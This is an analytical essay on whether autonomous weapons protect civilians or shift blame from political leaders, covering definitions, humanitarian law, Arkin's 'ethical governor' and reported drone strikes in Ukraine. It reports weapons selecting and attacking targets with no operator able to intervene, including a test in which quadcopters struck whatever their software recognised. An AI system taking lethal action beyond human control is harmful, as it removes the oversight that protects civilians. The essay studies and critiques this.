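# Do autonomous weapons protect civilians or shift responsibility away from political leaders?

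## What is an autonomous weapon, and what do people decide before it fires?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Armed forces have used simple versions for decades. Newer ones can search a wide area and tell one kind of vehicle from another, and diplomats in Geneva have argued for more than ten years over whether they need their own rules. Supporters say that such weapons can spare civilians because software doesn't panic or take revenge. Critics say that they let political leaders disown deaths that result from the leaders' own decisions to go to war, to pursue certain objectives, and to accept a certain level of civilian loss. Judging either claim requires understanding what the weapon does and how much people have already decided before it acts.

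### From switching on to firing

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, describes how an autonomous weapon works. A person activates the weapon. Its sensors then measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, weight, movement or a radio signal, and the weapon compares the reading with a stored "target profile", such as the radar signature of one type of military vehicle. When the two match, it strikes. The profile describes a type of object, so the person who activated the weapon will probably not know which particular object will trigger it, or exactly when and where.

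An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence. A landmine qualifies because its sensor can be a pressure plate and its target profile a weight, so a farmer sets it off as surely as a soldier does. Ship defences such as the US Navy's Phalanx, a gun that tracks and shoots down incoming missiles, also qualify. A sailor can supervise the gun and switch it off, but missiles arrive within seconds, and *Warfare* (2026), a short reference entry on these weapons, puts a person's ability to monitor and react far below the machine's. An offensive example, the Israeli Harpy, has been able to find enemy radars by their emissions and destroy them since the early 1990s. It is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target to crash into. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* counts the Harpy as arguably autonomous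 under the US Defense Department's definition, which covers weapons that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

According to the ICRC, armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships. They tend to use them where there are no civilians, or put up barriers to keep civilians out, and an operator nearly always watches and can intervene. Mines are the main exception, and the harm they did led states to ban or restrict them. A clean record for ship guns is therefore weak evidence that a weapon used against trucks near a town would be safe for civilians. The ICRC sees militaries moving towards a broader range of targets and more offensive uses.

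People often confuse three other technologies with autonomous weapons. A piloted drone is an uncrewed aircraft whose human operator chooses the target and steers the attack from a distance. Terminal guidance is software that steers a weapon through its last approach to a target a person has already chosen. According to Just Security, an operator flew early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, and gave up control only for the final dive, which the software could complete even if the radio link failed. A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets but leaves the attack to people. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons excludes both terminal guidance and decision support because a person selects the target, but an officer may still approve a computer's suggestion without checking it properly.

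Governments moved closer to a shared definition of lethal autonomous weapons in September 2026. They did so under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose parties decide by consensus. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that all 128 parties had agreed on basic elements of a definition after talks in an expert group. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, quote the central phrase, which requires a system to be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without an operator's intervention and with loss of life as the result. The text is not legally binding so far. In November, the Turkish news outlet Anews reported that the parties had given the expert group two more years and left open whether a binding treaty will follow.

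The hard cases depend on what "selecting" means. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the group's chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated an understanding for the record that a machine isn't selecting in the relevant sense if the people planning an attack have themselves determined a specific group of targets, such as one formation they have identified. On the same understanding, the machine is selecting if they have named only a class of targets, and the system works out which objects belong to it and attacks them. Under an earlier draft of the same text, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), a weapon can still count as autonomous when a human operator has set the parameters of the target.

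Even with that distinction, the choice of targets can pass from a person to software during a mission. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm after a particular formation of enemy tanks, seen from the air twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the swarm now searches the area for individual tanks, a person chose the formation, but software appears to be choosing the tanks. US policy doesn't settle whether the original approval still covers them.

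Sources also disagree somewhat over whether to classify a weapon by what it can do or by how an army uses it. In den Bosch firmly favours capability. Just Security gives more weight to policy, citing the Altius drone from the American company Anduril. The drone can recognise and track targets and coordinate in swarms, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each attack. Lundgren and Wood find a test of lethal capability too broad. Even a missile interceptor that aims only at other missiles is "capable of" killing people when the debris falls on a town. Capability may well be the better test for drafting a treaty, since an army can change its policy overnight. But how the weapon was used in the attack matters more for counting civilian deaths or deciding who should answer for them. If an operator approved the strike, the result is poor evidence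 of how well machines select targets, whatever the drone could have done alone.

### The chain of decisions

People make a series of decisions long before a weapon fires, and each decision limits the next. The table shows the usual arrangement. Details differ between states, and in a small operation one commander may make several of these decisions at once.

| Decision | Who normally takes it | What changes with an autonomous weapon |
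|---|---|---|
| Going to war | The head of state or government, often with the cabinet or legislature | Nothing |
| Objectives | Political leaders, advised by senior commanders | Nothing |
| Rules of engagement and civilian-harm limits | Defence ministers and senior commanders, with military lawyers | People still set them, but someone must turn them into settings and limits on use |
| Target types, area and duration | Commanders of the operation | People still choose, with less chance to correct the choice later |
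| Activation | A unit commander or operator | This becomes the last decision that a person has to take |
| The single attack: this object, here, now | A pilot, gunner or commander | The machine selects the object and the moment |

Rules of engagement are standing orders about when and against whom troops may use force. A civilian-harm limit is the number of expected civilian deaths a commander may accept without higher approval. Higher authorities set both, and so shape thousands of attacks they will never see.

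Suppose a government goes to war to retake a province, and its generals decide to attack the enemy's air defences first. A commander orders radar-hunting munitions over a district twenty kilometres square for two hours and has them set to home in only on emissions from one type of military radar. An officer launches them. People have made every decision so far, but they haven't decided which radar the munitions will hit, exactly when, or what will be next to it. If an enemy crew has parked its radar beside a clinic, a pilot might see the clinic and break off the attack. A munition will break off only if someone foresaw clinics and built in a way to recognise them, or if a supervisor notices in time and has a working link to the munition.

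So the commander's control over a single attack lies mainly in the limits set beforehand. The ICRC lists these as the type of target, the size of the area, how long the weapon stays active and how many strikes it may carry out. Widening any of them means the commander knows less about what he or she is authorising. The ICRC also objects to saying that the machine makes a "decision", and holds that a human always decides to launch the weapon, and so to carry out the attack. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether it is fair to blame the commander for a strike that he or she couldn't have foreseen, a dispute philosophers call the problem of the responsibility gap.

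The table also bears on the critics' charge, because the machine takes over only the bottom row. A minister who blames the software for a family's death may be right about why that house was hit rather than the next one, and may still have chosen the war, the objective and the number of deaths that commanders could accept.

### What the law asks of each attack

The main legal protections for civilians under attack come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Some states have never joined it, as Türkiye stressed in the September talks, but the ICRC regards its core rules as customary law, which would bind even states that haven't joined. These rules impose three duties, which apply to autonomous weapons as they do to rifles.

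Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. Article 48 states the principle, Articles 51 and 52 protect civilians and civilian objects, and Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective. A warship is a military objective by its nature, but a lorry that soldiers have borrowed is one only while they use it, and to a sensor it may look the same as a lorry full of people fleeing. Lawyers also disagree about how specific a "specific military objective" has to be. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2023) notes that some would accept a whole class of targets, which would make the law much easier to satisfy with a stored target profile.

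The proportionality rule bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage expected (Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii)). The attacker has to make this judgment before the attack. A pilot can make it about one building at one moment, but the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know which object will trigger the strike or who will be near it. On the ICRC's reading, the user therefore has to be satisfied that every strike the weapon might carry out, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active, would be proportionate.

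Article 57 sets out the precautions an attacker must take to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective (57(2)(a)(i)). They must also choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm (57(2)(a)(ii)), and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive (57(2)(b)). "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so the law can require more of an attacker who has a better sensor or a longer-lasting radio link.

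Legal writers on autonomous weapons disagree most sharply about verification. The ICRC reasons that people must make the legal assessments, and that they can do so only before activation because nobody intervenes afterwards. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, divides verification into four parts: gathering information, judging its reliability, determining the target's legal character, and identifying the individual target. The last part concerns the actual person or object under attack, so on Sari's account nobody can complete the duty to verify when the weapon is activated. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* gives the example of a commander who knows that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, but not whether the object a sensor has just detected is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

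Under the ICRC's approach, the user must set limits so tight that no ice-cream van could trigger a strike. Under Sari's, the machine may carry out part of the verification, so how often it makes mistakes matters a great deal. The two approaches probably lead to the same result far out at sea. In a city, the ICRC's condition is very hard to meet, and Sari's approach requires error rates measured in conditions like those of the actual fighting.

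### Deaths per attack and deaths in total

All three duties apply to each attack separately. Some states say that attackers should weigh military advantage over an attack "as a whole", but the ICRC points out that even this must be a finite event with defined limits. None of the duties limits the number of attacks in a war or the total number of civilians killed, so a campaign of entirely lawful attacks can still kill a great many people.

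This is why the phrase "civilian protection" is slippery. It can mean fewer deaths per attack or fewer deaths in total, and the two are connected by a simple formula:

total civilian deaths = number of attacks × mean civilian deaths per attack

In a hypothetical example, an air force carries out 100 attacks that kill an average of 2 civilians each, so 200 civilians die. It then adopts a weapon that halves the average to 1. If the number of attacks stays at 100, total deaths fall to 100. But if the new weapon is so cheap or easy to approve that the air force carries out 300 attacks, 300 civilians die, which is 100 more than before even though each attack kills fewer on average.

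The break-even point is easy to derive. Call the original number of attacks N and the original mean m, so the original total is N × m. Let the new weapon cut deaths per attack by a share r, and let the number of attacks grow by a factor g. The new total is gN × (1 − r)m. It equals the old total when g × (1 − r) = 1, which is to say when

g = 1/(1 − r)

More frequent attacks can cancel out a reduction in civilian harm per attack. A 25 per cent rise in attacks cancels out a 20 per cent reduction, but it takes twice as many attacks to cancel out a 50 per cent reduction and ten times as many to cancel out a 90 per cent reduction.

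The formula calculates a total and doesn't predict what an army will do. The mean has to include the extra attacks, which may be aimed at less important targets in more crowded places. It can also obscure very deadly attacks. If 99 attacks kill one person each and one kills 101, the mean is still two. The count should include people who die later because a strike cut off power or water, though these deaths are harder to trace. The total should be compared with what would have happened without the new weapon. If the weapon replaces artillery fire that would have hit the same town anyway, the number of attacks may not rise at all, in which case total deaths fall by the same proportion as deaths per attack.

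That leaves two questions. Do autonomous weapons reduce the number of civilians who die, in total as well as per attack? And do they help political leaders escape responsibility for the deaths that remain? Both answers could be yes, because how many people die is a separate matter from who answers for it, though people on each side of the debate often write as if a yes to one meant a no to the other. In the invented campaign with 100 attacks, the new weapon saves 100 lives, and the government may still persuade voters that a software fault caused the other 100 deaths. Escaping blame can also affect the number of deaths. If leaders who expect no blame order more than 200 attacks, the total will be higher than it was before they had the weapon.

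## How could autonomous weapons reduce harm to civilians?

The case that autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians per attack rests on several separate arguments, some much better than others. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for the CCW's expert group, lists five ways autonomy could spare civilians. Weapons could disarm or destroy themselves, commanders could know more about where civilians are, planners could better predict a strike's effects, software could find and engage targets more accurately, and troops would less often have to shoot back immediately in self-defence. The United States repeated this list in *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020), a statement urging the group to start cataloguing examples.

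But many of the American examples aren't autonomous weapons in the usual sense. They include software that searches drone video for analysts and programs that estimate collateral damage in minutes instead of hours or days, both of which leave the attack to people. The AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile, uses terminal guidance. A few of the examples do pick their own targets, such as the CBU-105, a bomb whose submunitions use sensors to find tanks. The list is decent evidence that computers can help armies kill fewer civilians, but much weaker evidence on the disputed question of whether armies should let software choose the targets.

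### Holding fire

Troops under attack have little time to work out who is shooting and who just lives nearby. The United States argues that machines can relieve some of this pressure. If a robot scouts ahead of a patrol, an ambush hits the robot first, and the soldiers further back have time to look again before they shoot. Some devices use microphones to locate gunfire in less than a second. Others shoot down incoming mortar rounds, which gives commanders time to consider how to respond.

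Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who wrote *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), has long argued that robots could behave better than soldiers, partly because they needn't protect themselves. This advantage holds only if commanders are willing to lose the machine. An army that owns few robots, or sends them in alongside its soldiers, may well want them to shoot back. In Arkin's design, a robot's own safety can never justify a civilian's death, but he allows it to defend soldiers under attack.

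The more basic objection is that a remotely piloted drone has nobody on board either. Much of the benefit comes from keeping the operator far from danger, which a government can do without letting software choose targets. Autonomy helps when the radio link fails or a threat arrives too fast for a person to react. The mortar defences are a good example, but a gun that fires at mortar shells doesn't have to distinguish civilians from fighters.

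Supporters also point out that machines don't feel fear or want revenge. *Myths vs. Fact* (2025), written by campaigners who want a treaty on autonomous weapons, acknowledges the argument that a machine doesn't get tired or nervous, so it could avoid the killings that happen when a frightened soldier shoots first. It replies that bad code, biased data and misread situations can kill civilians too, and that software which is good at telling people apart would also suit a government that wanted to commit genocide. That seems right. Removing emotion helps when a soldier might depart from decent orders, but a soldier's horror may be the only thing that stops him from carrying out criminal ones.

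### Smaller warheads

The United States cites the Thanh Hoa bridge, a supply route in the Vietnam War, to show the value of accuracy. American aircraft attacked it on hundreds of sorties over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. If a military can destroy a target with fewer bombs, fewer will miss. An accurate weapon can also carry a smaller charge. Examples include the DAGR, a missile then under development that was meant to put a 10-pound warhead within a metre of its target, and the Small Diameter Bomb II, which weighs about 200 pounds and can search for and classify targets.

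This is probably the most solid of the arguments, but the figures measure only how close a weapon lands to the point it aims at. A missile that lands within a metre of the wrong car still counts as accurate. The United States gives no error rate for target recognition in any of its examples, and in the bridge example, people had picked the target. With smaller warheads, commanders may also approve strikes in streets where they would never have dropped a 500-pound bomb, and the extra strikes could cancel out the gain.

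### Calling off an attack, and recording it

A weapon can limit the damage it does by destroying itself. Anti-aircraft guns often fire rounds that explode in the air so that those that miss don't fall on homes. The United States also cites Pentagon policy, under which an autonomous weapon should finish its attack within the time its commander intended. If it doesn't, it should stop or request further input from an operator.

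A timer is a simple and effective way to limit how long the danger lasts, but it can't detect that a school bus has just turned into the road. A supervisor might notice the bus and stop the attack, but the ICRC (2019) says this requires awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a working radio link or physical control. The ICRC also holds that a self-deactivation feature doesn't by itself satisfy the legal duty to take precautions. The United States cites the 1996 rules on mines as recognising the value of self-destruct mechanisms, but the ICRC points out that an overwhelming majority of states judged those rules inadequate for anti-personnel mines and opted a year later to ban such mines altogether.

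Autonomous weapons can also keep records of their attacks. Arkin wanted reports of questionable attacks to go back to military lawyers, and told the science writer Paul Hyman that this would "hopefully" discourage soldiers from carrying out illegal ones. This might work if the army keeps the records and lets someone independent read them. But the records contain only what the system registered. If the software labelled a minibus as a troop carrier with 97 per cent certainty, the log will show a lawful attack on a troop carrier, and investigators will still need someone to inspect the wreck.

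### What soldiers told the Army's survey team

Some of the evidence that human soldiers are a poor standard comes from Iraq. In 2006, at the commanding general's request, the Army Surgeon General sent a team there to study the troops' mental health. Between 28 August and 3 October, the team collected anonymous questionnaires from 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines and held interviews and focus groups. Its report, *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006), usually called MHAT-IV, describes the first of the Army's regular surveys in Iraq to include questions about battlefield ethics.

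JURIST's *Pentagon troop survey finds abusing Iraqi non-combatants broadly accepted* (2007) reports that only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. More than a third thought torture should be allowed to save a comrade's life. One in ten said they had mistreated non-combatants or damaged property when it wasn't necessary, and fewer than half would report a member of their own team for unethical behaviour. Human Rights First's *Statement on U.S. Military Mental Health Report* adds that 17 per cent of each group thought all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents.

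Stress seems to have made misconduct more common. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reported that misconduct rose with stress, and that soldiers who screened positive for mental health problems were twice as likely to have hit or kicked a non-combatant. This is only a correlation, since hard fighting could have caused both the distress and the violence. In the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, an official took comfort in believing that troops who had such ideas did not act on them. That seems to conflict with the finding that one in ten admitted doing something of the kind.

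The survey supports Arkin's premise that people under stress often behave badly, but it is weak evidence of how many civilians they kill. The one-in-ten figure includes soldiers who admitted only to breaking a door. A loitering munition would not have stopped a soldier from smashing a door or kicking a prisoner, because it would not have been there. The survey also covered ground troops, while many of the weapons in the American list would replace other missiles, bombs and guns.

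People can also change their behaviour. The Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), a report to Congress, included strategies to improve ethics training, so a fair comparison would be between future machines and soldiers who have had that training. Human Rights First blamed senior officials for encouraging abuse by equivocating about torture. If it was right, engineers writing software for the same officials might well have built part of the problem into the machines.

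Larry Lewis, an American analyst of civilian casualties, focuses on a different kind of human error, misidentification. He draws on studies from Afghanistan, where troops mistook civilians for fighters. Identifying targets is closer to what a targeting machine would do, so these studies are probably a better starting point than a survey about attitudes. Troops who misidentify a farmer may be calm and well-meaning, so ethics training won't necessarily help them, but a better sensor might.

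Even so, we can't conclude from human error alone that machines would do better. We would need to compare the error rates of people and machines against similar targets in similar places. Human and machine mistakes may also spread differently. A soldier who panics at a checkpoint may kill everyone in one car, while a mistake in a target profile is present in every copy of the weapon and will repeat until someone notices and corrects it.

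### How Arkin's governor would withhold fire

Arkin expects robots to behave more ethically than soldiers, though not perfectly. His team at Georgia Tech, funded by the US Army Research Office, built a prototype of an "ethical governor", a program that can block an attack proposed by the robot's software before the hardware carries it out. Arkin named it after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast.

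People first have to write the rules in a form that a computer can check. The record for each rule gives its type (forbidding an attack or requiring one), its source, whether it is switched on for this mission, a description in plain English, and a logical formula. For example, the rule protecting cultural sites applies when the robot has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. Rules from the laws of war go into a long-term store, and changing them requires two-key permission. Rules of engagement go into a separate store for each mission.

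The robot's sensors then supply a label for the possible target, such as "combatant", and a number for how certain the label is. Commanders set the lowest acceptable certainty before the mission. The program turns the sensor data, maps and mission orders into statements that are true or false, and does this afresh every time the robot proposes to fire. Once commanders have authorised lethal force and somebody has accepted responsibility for it, the program goes through these checks:

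1. Is the label certain enough? If it isn't, the robot holds fire, though it may move to get a better look.
2. Is any prohibition true? A single one blocks the attack.
3. Is any obligation true, meaning that the rules of engagement require an attack on this kind of target? If none is, the robot holds fire even where the law would let it shoot.
4. Can it destroy the target without too much harm to civilians? The program takes the most effective weapon and searches for the release point with the least expected harm. It tries a weaker weapon only if the harm is still too great.

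In symbols, with λ for the certainty of the label and τ for the minimum that commanders have set, the robot may fire only if

λ ≥ τ, and no prohibition is true, and at least one obligation is true, and expected harm ≤ the limit for that target

The limit on collateral damage depends on the target's priority, from 1 to 5. In the prototype, priority 1 justified none and priority 5 justified a high level. If the attack fails a check, the governor stops it and signals to the robot's planning software which rule blocked it.

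Arkin's team tried this on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside the zone where it was allowed to attack. The governor blocked the strike because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In the other, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor allowed the attack after finding a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

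The taxi example shows how much people had decided in advance. In the team's invented figures, the bomb had a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy and could hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A Hellfire missile had a 20 per cent chance and a radius of 20 feet. Since the program starts with the most effective weapon and stops when it finds an acceptable result, it never evaluated the missile, which might have spared the taxi. Reversing the order would protect civilians better but destroy fewer convoys. People have to choose that order and set the priorities and limits.

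Probably no army has fielded the whole design. When Hyman asked whether the Pentagon meant to use it, Arkin said he had handed in the project and got "little or no feedback", although officials kept talking to him. He told Weng, in an interview for the website Robohub, that his group had developed a version for health care. Simpler related systems do exist. The United States, for example, describes a remotely operated gun mount for vehicles with programmable no-fire zones, which work like the prohibitions in Arkin's second check.

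That gun mount also suggests a use for the governor that critics of autonomous weapons could accept. A program that can only block attacks would work just as well on attacks that people propose. It could stop a tired pilot from bombing near a hospital without letting software choose targets. Smaller warheads, self-destruct timers and logs would also work when people choose the targets. The strongest humanitarian arguments support machines that restrain people, and they apply to target-selecting machines only when no person can take part in time.

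### What the sensors have to recognise

Every check in the governor depends on correct labels. Arkin's team called accurate recognition a major assumption of their research, and in both scenarios the simulated drone had already identified its targets with confidence.

Surrender is the hardest case. If a target surrenders or is wounded, the governor reclassifies him as a non-combatant and signals friendly forces to take him prisoner. That is the right response, but it depends on sensors detecting the surrender or injury. The ICRC points out that there is no single agreed way to surrender. Belgium and France treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. A soldier laying down a rifle may make much the same movements as one about to raise it, and a wounded man may lie still or wave his arms in pain. The ICRC warns that an army sending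 out swarms that couldn't recognise these signs might break the rule against fighting so as to leave no survivors.

A related problem is deciding when a civilian can lawfully be attacked. Someone who steals weapons from a base is a lawful target if he does it to help the enemy but stays protected if he means to sell them, and camera footage can't show which he intends. Additional Protocol I presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, but it doesn't specify how much doubt rules out an attack. Arkin's design can't run without a numerical threshold, and the ICRC denies that the judgment can be reduced to a number.

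Supporters can fairly reply that the technology keeps improving. In its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned against banning weapons based on what technology could do at the time, and pointed to the sensors that help self-driving cars avoid pedestrians. The warning was reasonable, as software has since become far better at recognising objects. But the comparison with cars is limited because pedestrians want to be seen, while soldiers hide, use decoys and paint their trucks to look like something else. The ICRC describes AI systems as "particularly vulnerable to failure" in such adversarial settings.

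Good recognition may still not be enough, for a reason that has nothing to do with camouflage. Suppose a weapon searches an area with 10 military trucks and 990 civilian ones. It correctly picks out 95 per cent of the military trucks and mistakes only 1 per cent of the civilian ones for military. If it attacks everything that matches, then on average it will hit

10 × 0.95 = 9.5 military trucks and 990 × 0.01 = 9.9 civilian trucks

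More than half of the weapon's strikes land on civilians. In a desert with 10 trucks of each kind, the same weapon would hit an average of 9.5 military trucks and 0.1 civilian ones, so about 1 per cent of its strikes would hit civilians. These numbers are invented, but the effect is general, so a weapon that does well on a test range may do much worse in a town. Camouflage also raises the civilian share. If the enemy disguises its trucks so well that the weapon finds only half of them, civilians take two-thirds of the strikes, even though the weapon is no more likely than before to mistake any given civilian truck for a military one.

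In the same example, the weapon could look twice and attack only if it classified the truck as military both times. If the two errors were independent, it would mistake only 1 civilian truck in 10,000 for a military one, and about 1 per cent of its strikes would hit civilians, even near the town. This is probably the strongest argument for a weapon that can wait. But the errors usually won't be independent. A farm truck with a tarpaulin over its frame looks like an army truck on the first pass and will look like one on the next. Waiting helps when it provides new information, for instance because the driver gets out.

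### Between launch and strike

The ICRC's main answer to such hopes is that whoever launches the weapon can't fully predict its strikes. It made this point in *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*, published in the same month as the American working paper, and gives several reasons in the March 2026 edition of its position paper. Weather and darkness can affect sensors, an enemy can hack or deceive the weapon, and the weapon can interact with other weapons in unplanned ways. Swarms may behave in ways that users can express only as probabilities. Some weapons' software could keep learning after launch, so that it no longer works as it did when lawyers reviewed it. The ICRC thinks such weapons would probably be unlawful everywhere, because using one would be "tantamount to blind firing".

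Circumstances also change when the weapon works perfectly, and time matters a good deal here. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance in any minute that civilians will move next to a target. Over t minutes, the chance that they do so at least once is

1 − 0.99^t

That comes to 2 per cent for a weapon that strikes after two minutes and about 70 per cent for one that waits two hours. The ability to wait makes a machine safer if it keeps looking and understands what it sees, but more dangerous if it doesn't.

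A defender of autonomous weapons could answer that older weapons are often worse. A rocket fired at a map reference can't respond to anything that happens after launch, while a munition with a camera might detect the bus. This is a good argument for replacing the rocket, but it is weaker for an army that has other choices, because the ICRC reads the duty of precautions as requiring an attacker to compare the weapons it could feasibly use. If another weapon would have let a person see the bus and stop the attack, the law may require that weapon. An army with a piloted drone over the road and a working link to it would struggle to justify using an autonomous weapon instead.

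## What has happened to civilians where autonomous and piloted drones were used?

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On the evening of 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city less than twenty kilometres from the front, hit the wall of a building next to it and exploded. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. An early local report, RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026), put the number of injured at nine, including an eight-year-old boy.

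In August, the New York Times reported that nobody had been steering the drone, citing Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the investigators who examined the wreckage. Two independent Russian news sites, Meduza in *NYT* (2026) and The Insider, summarise their account. Operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station and left its software to pick the exact target on arrival. The software had been trained to recognise propane tanks, so the drone was probably heading for those, but it failed to steer round a nearby building.

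The claim that software chose the target depends mainly on the drone's code. Ukrainian experts who read the unencrypted module said the code showed which kinds of object the system had learned to attack. The other evidence is weaker. The drone had a camera but no antenna for an operator's signals, and none of the half-dozen drones in its group was transmitting. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, points out that a missing antenna proves little on its own, because a drone can also fly a programmed route to a fixed point. Investigators also found a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. It could have run image-recognition software, or it could have only compared the ground below with stored pictures to keep the drone on course.

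Outsiders have confirmed much less. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones that had failed to explode. Nvidia recognised its product but couldn't tell from a photograph what the software did. The newspaper didn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Ukraine also has an interest in portraying Russia as the country that lets machines kill civilians. But Ukrainian officials didn't invent the technology to explain this attack, because Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, had already described a drone of the same type, the Molniya, carrying only a camera and a computer, in a post covered by Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the strike the first documented case of such a Russian drone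 killing civilians, if the findings hold up.

Even if every detail is right, the drone may not count as an autonomous weapon. The chair of the UN expert group has said that a machine isn't selecting targets if the people planning the attack have already determined a specific group of them. The operators here chose one petrol station, and the propane tanks on its forecourt look a lot like a specific group. A drone sent to find any propane tank in the district would be a much clearer case of an autonomous weapon. Ukrainian descriptions of the drone differ. According to Rzeczpospolita, the colonel in charge of Zaporizhzhia's air defences said that machines are deciding whom to strike, while a drone expert from Kharkiv called it a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track particular objects.

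The reported error was a collision with a building, so the deaths also don't look like a failure to tell civilians from soldiers. A pilot with live video might have avoided the building, but carrying out the same orders would then have meant hitting propane tanks at a petrol station, which could easily have killed more people. People chose the station and trained the software to look for propane tanks, so better recognition would only have made the drone better at hitting the target they intended.

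### Ukraine's own tests

Ukraine has tried similar technology, although its official position is that a person must decide on each strike. In June 2026, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told journalists about a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar roughly two years earlier, according to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*. He said ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres to a stretch of the front and switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they were to attack anything their software recognised as a target. The operators had no video and no way to intervene. Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards, and Kokhanovskyy said the quadcopters had hit a couple of soldiers and one truck.

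If this is true, the attack was more autonomous than the one in Zaporizhzhia, because people had chosen only an area. But the company released no footage or other proof, according to 24 Kanal's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv hasn't confirmed the test. The reported hits on a couple of soldiers and a truck probably don't account for all ten drones. Some may have crashed, missed, or hit something that nobody reported. UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* points out that it is also unclear how the drones compared with human pilots. Kokhanovskyy said that whatever the drones found in the area would be dead, so civilians would be safe from such a weapon only if it found none there.

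The defence ministry's rules prevented the test from being repeated. Danylo Polozhukhno, a major in a Ukrainian drone regiment that had no part in the test, said that his unit uses software to lock on to targets and steer drones over the last few metres, but never to select and strike a target without an operator. Meduza reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has acknowledged that Ukraine used Russian-annexed Crimea to test systems that select their own targets. Both men may be right, because Polozhukhno was describing only his own regiment.

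So far, there are no reports of anyone dying in the Crimean tests. That is hard to interpret without knowing how many attacks there were. Suppose a weapon killed a civilian in 1 attack out of every 100 on average. It would have about an even chance of getting through 69 attacks without killing one, since

0.99^69 ≈ 0.50

If a weapon killed civilians in about 1 in 100 attacks, a run without a civilian death would become surprising only after about 300 attacks, when its probability would be about 5 per cent. A short series of tests can therefore show that a weapon is very dangerous, but not that it is safe. Testers may also not learn of a death if the drone has no video link to show them whom it hit.

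A 2021 UN report suggested that the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter, might have attacked autonomously in Libya in 2020. Nobody confirmed that it killed anyone, according to Glavcom, so the case doesn't show how such weapons affect civilians.

### The Hornet and the test range

The Hornet, an American-designed drone that Ukrainian brigades fly against Russian supply convoys, is hard to classify as autonomous or piloted. It costs about $6,000, carries a 4.5-kilogram payload and can fly more than 100 kilometres. In Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), a republished France 24 investigation, the military analyst George Barros says that the Hornet can recognise and select a truck or armoured vehicle without a connection to its pilot. But he adds that the precise role of AI remains unclear. The manufacturer wouldn't comment on how the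 drone is steered, and the Ukrainian army didn't reply. Photographs taken by Russians show antennas in its wings, so a pilot may well choose the target whenever the link holds. In that case, the same drone could be piloted on one flight and autonomous on another, and its wreckage would look the same either way.

A Russian Telegram channel that studies Ukrainian drones credits the Hornet with a success rate above 80 per cent. Russian sources have little reason to overstate a Ukrainian weapon's success, though bloggers who want better jammers might exaggerate the threat. The bigger problem is that "success" could mean reaching the road, hitting a vehicle or hitting a military vehicle, and only the last would help measure the risk to civilians. Nine of the 13 strike videos that France 24 examined came from more than 80 kilometres behind the front, and some Hornets have flown as far as the edge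 of occupied Mariupol. Civilian lorries are probably more common there than near the trenches, which increases the risk of mistaking one for a military vehicle. The brigades choose which videos to post, and they are unlikely to post any that show a strike on a civilian vehicle.

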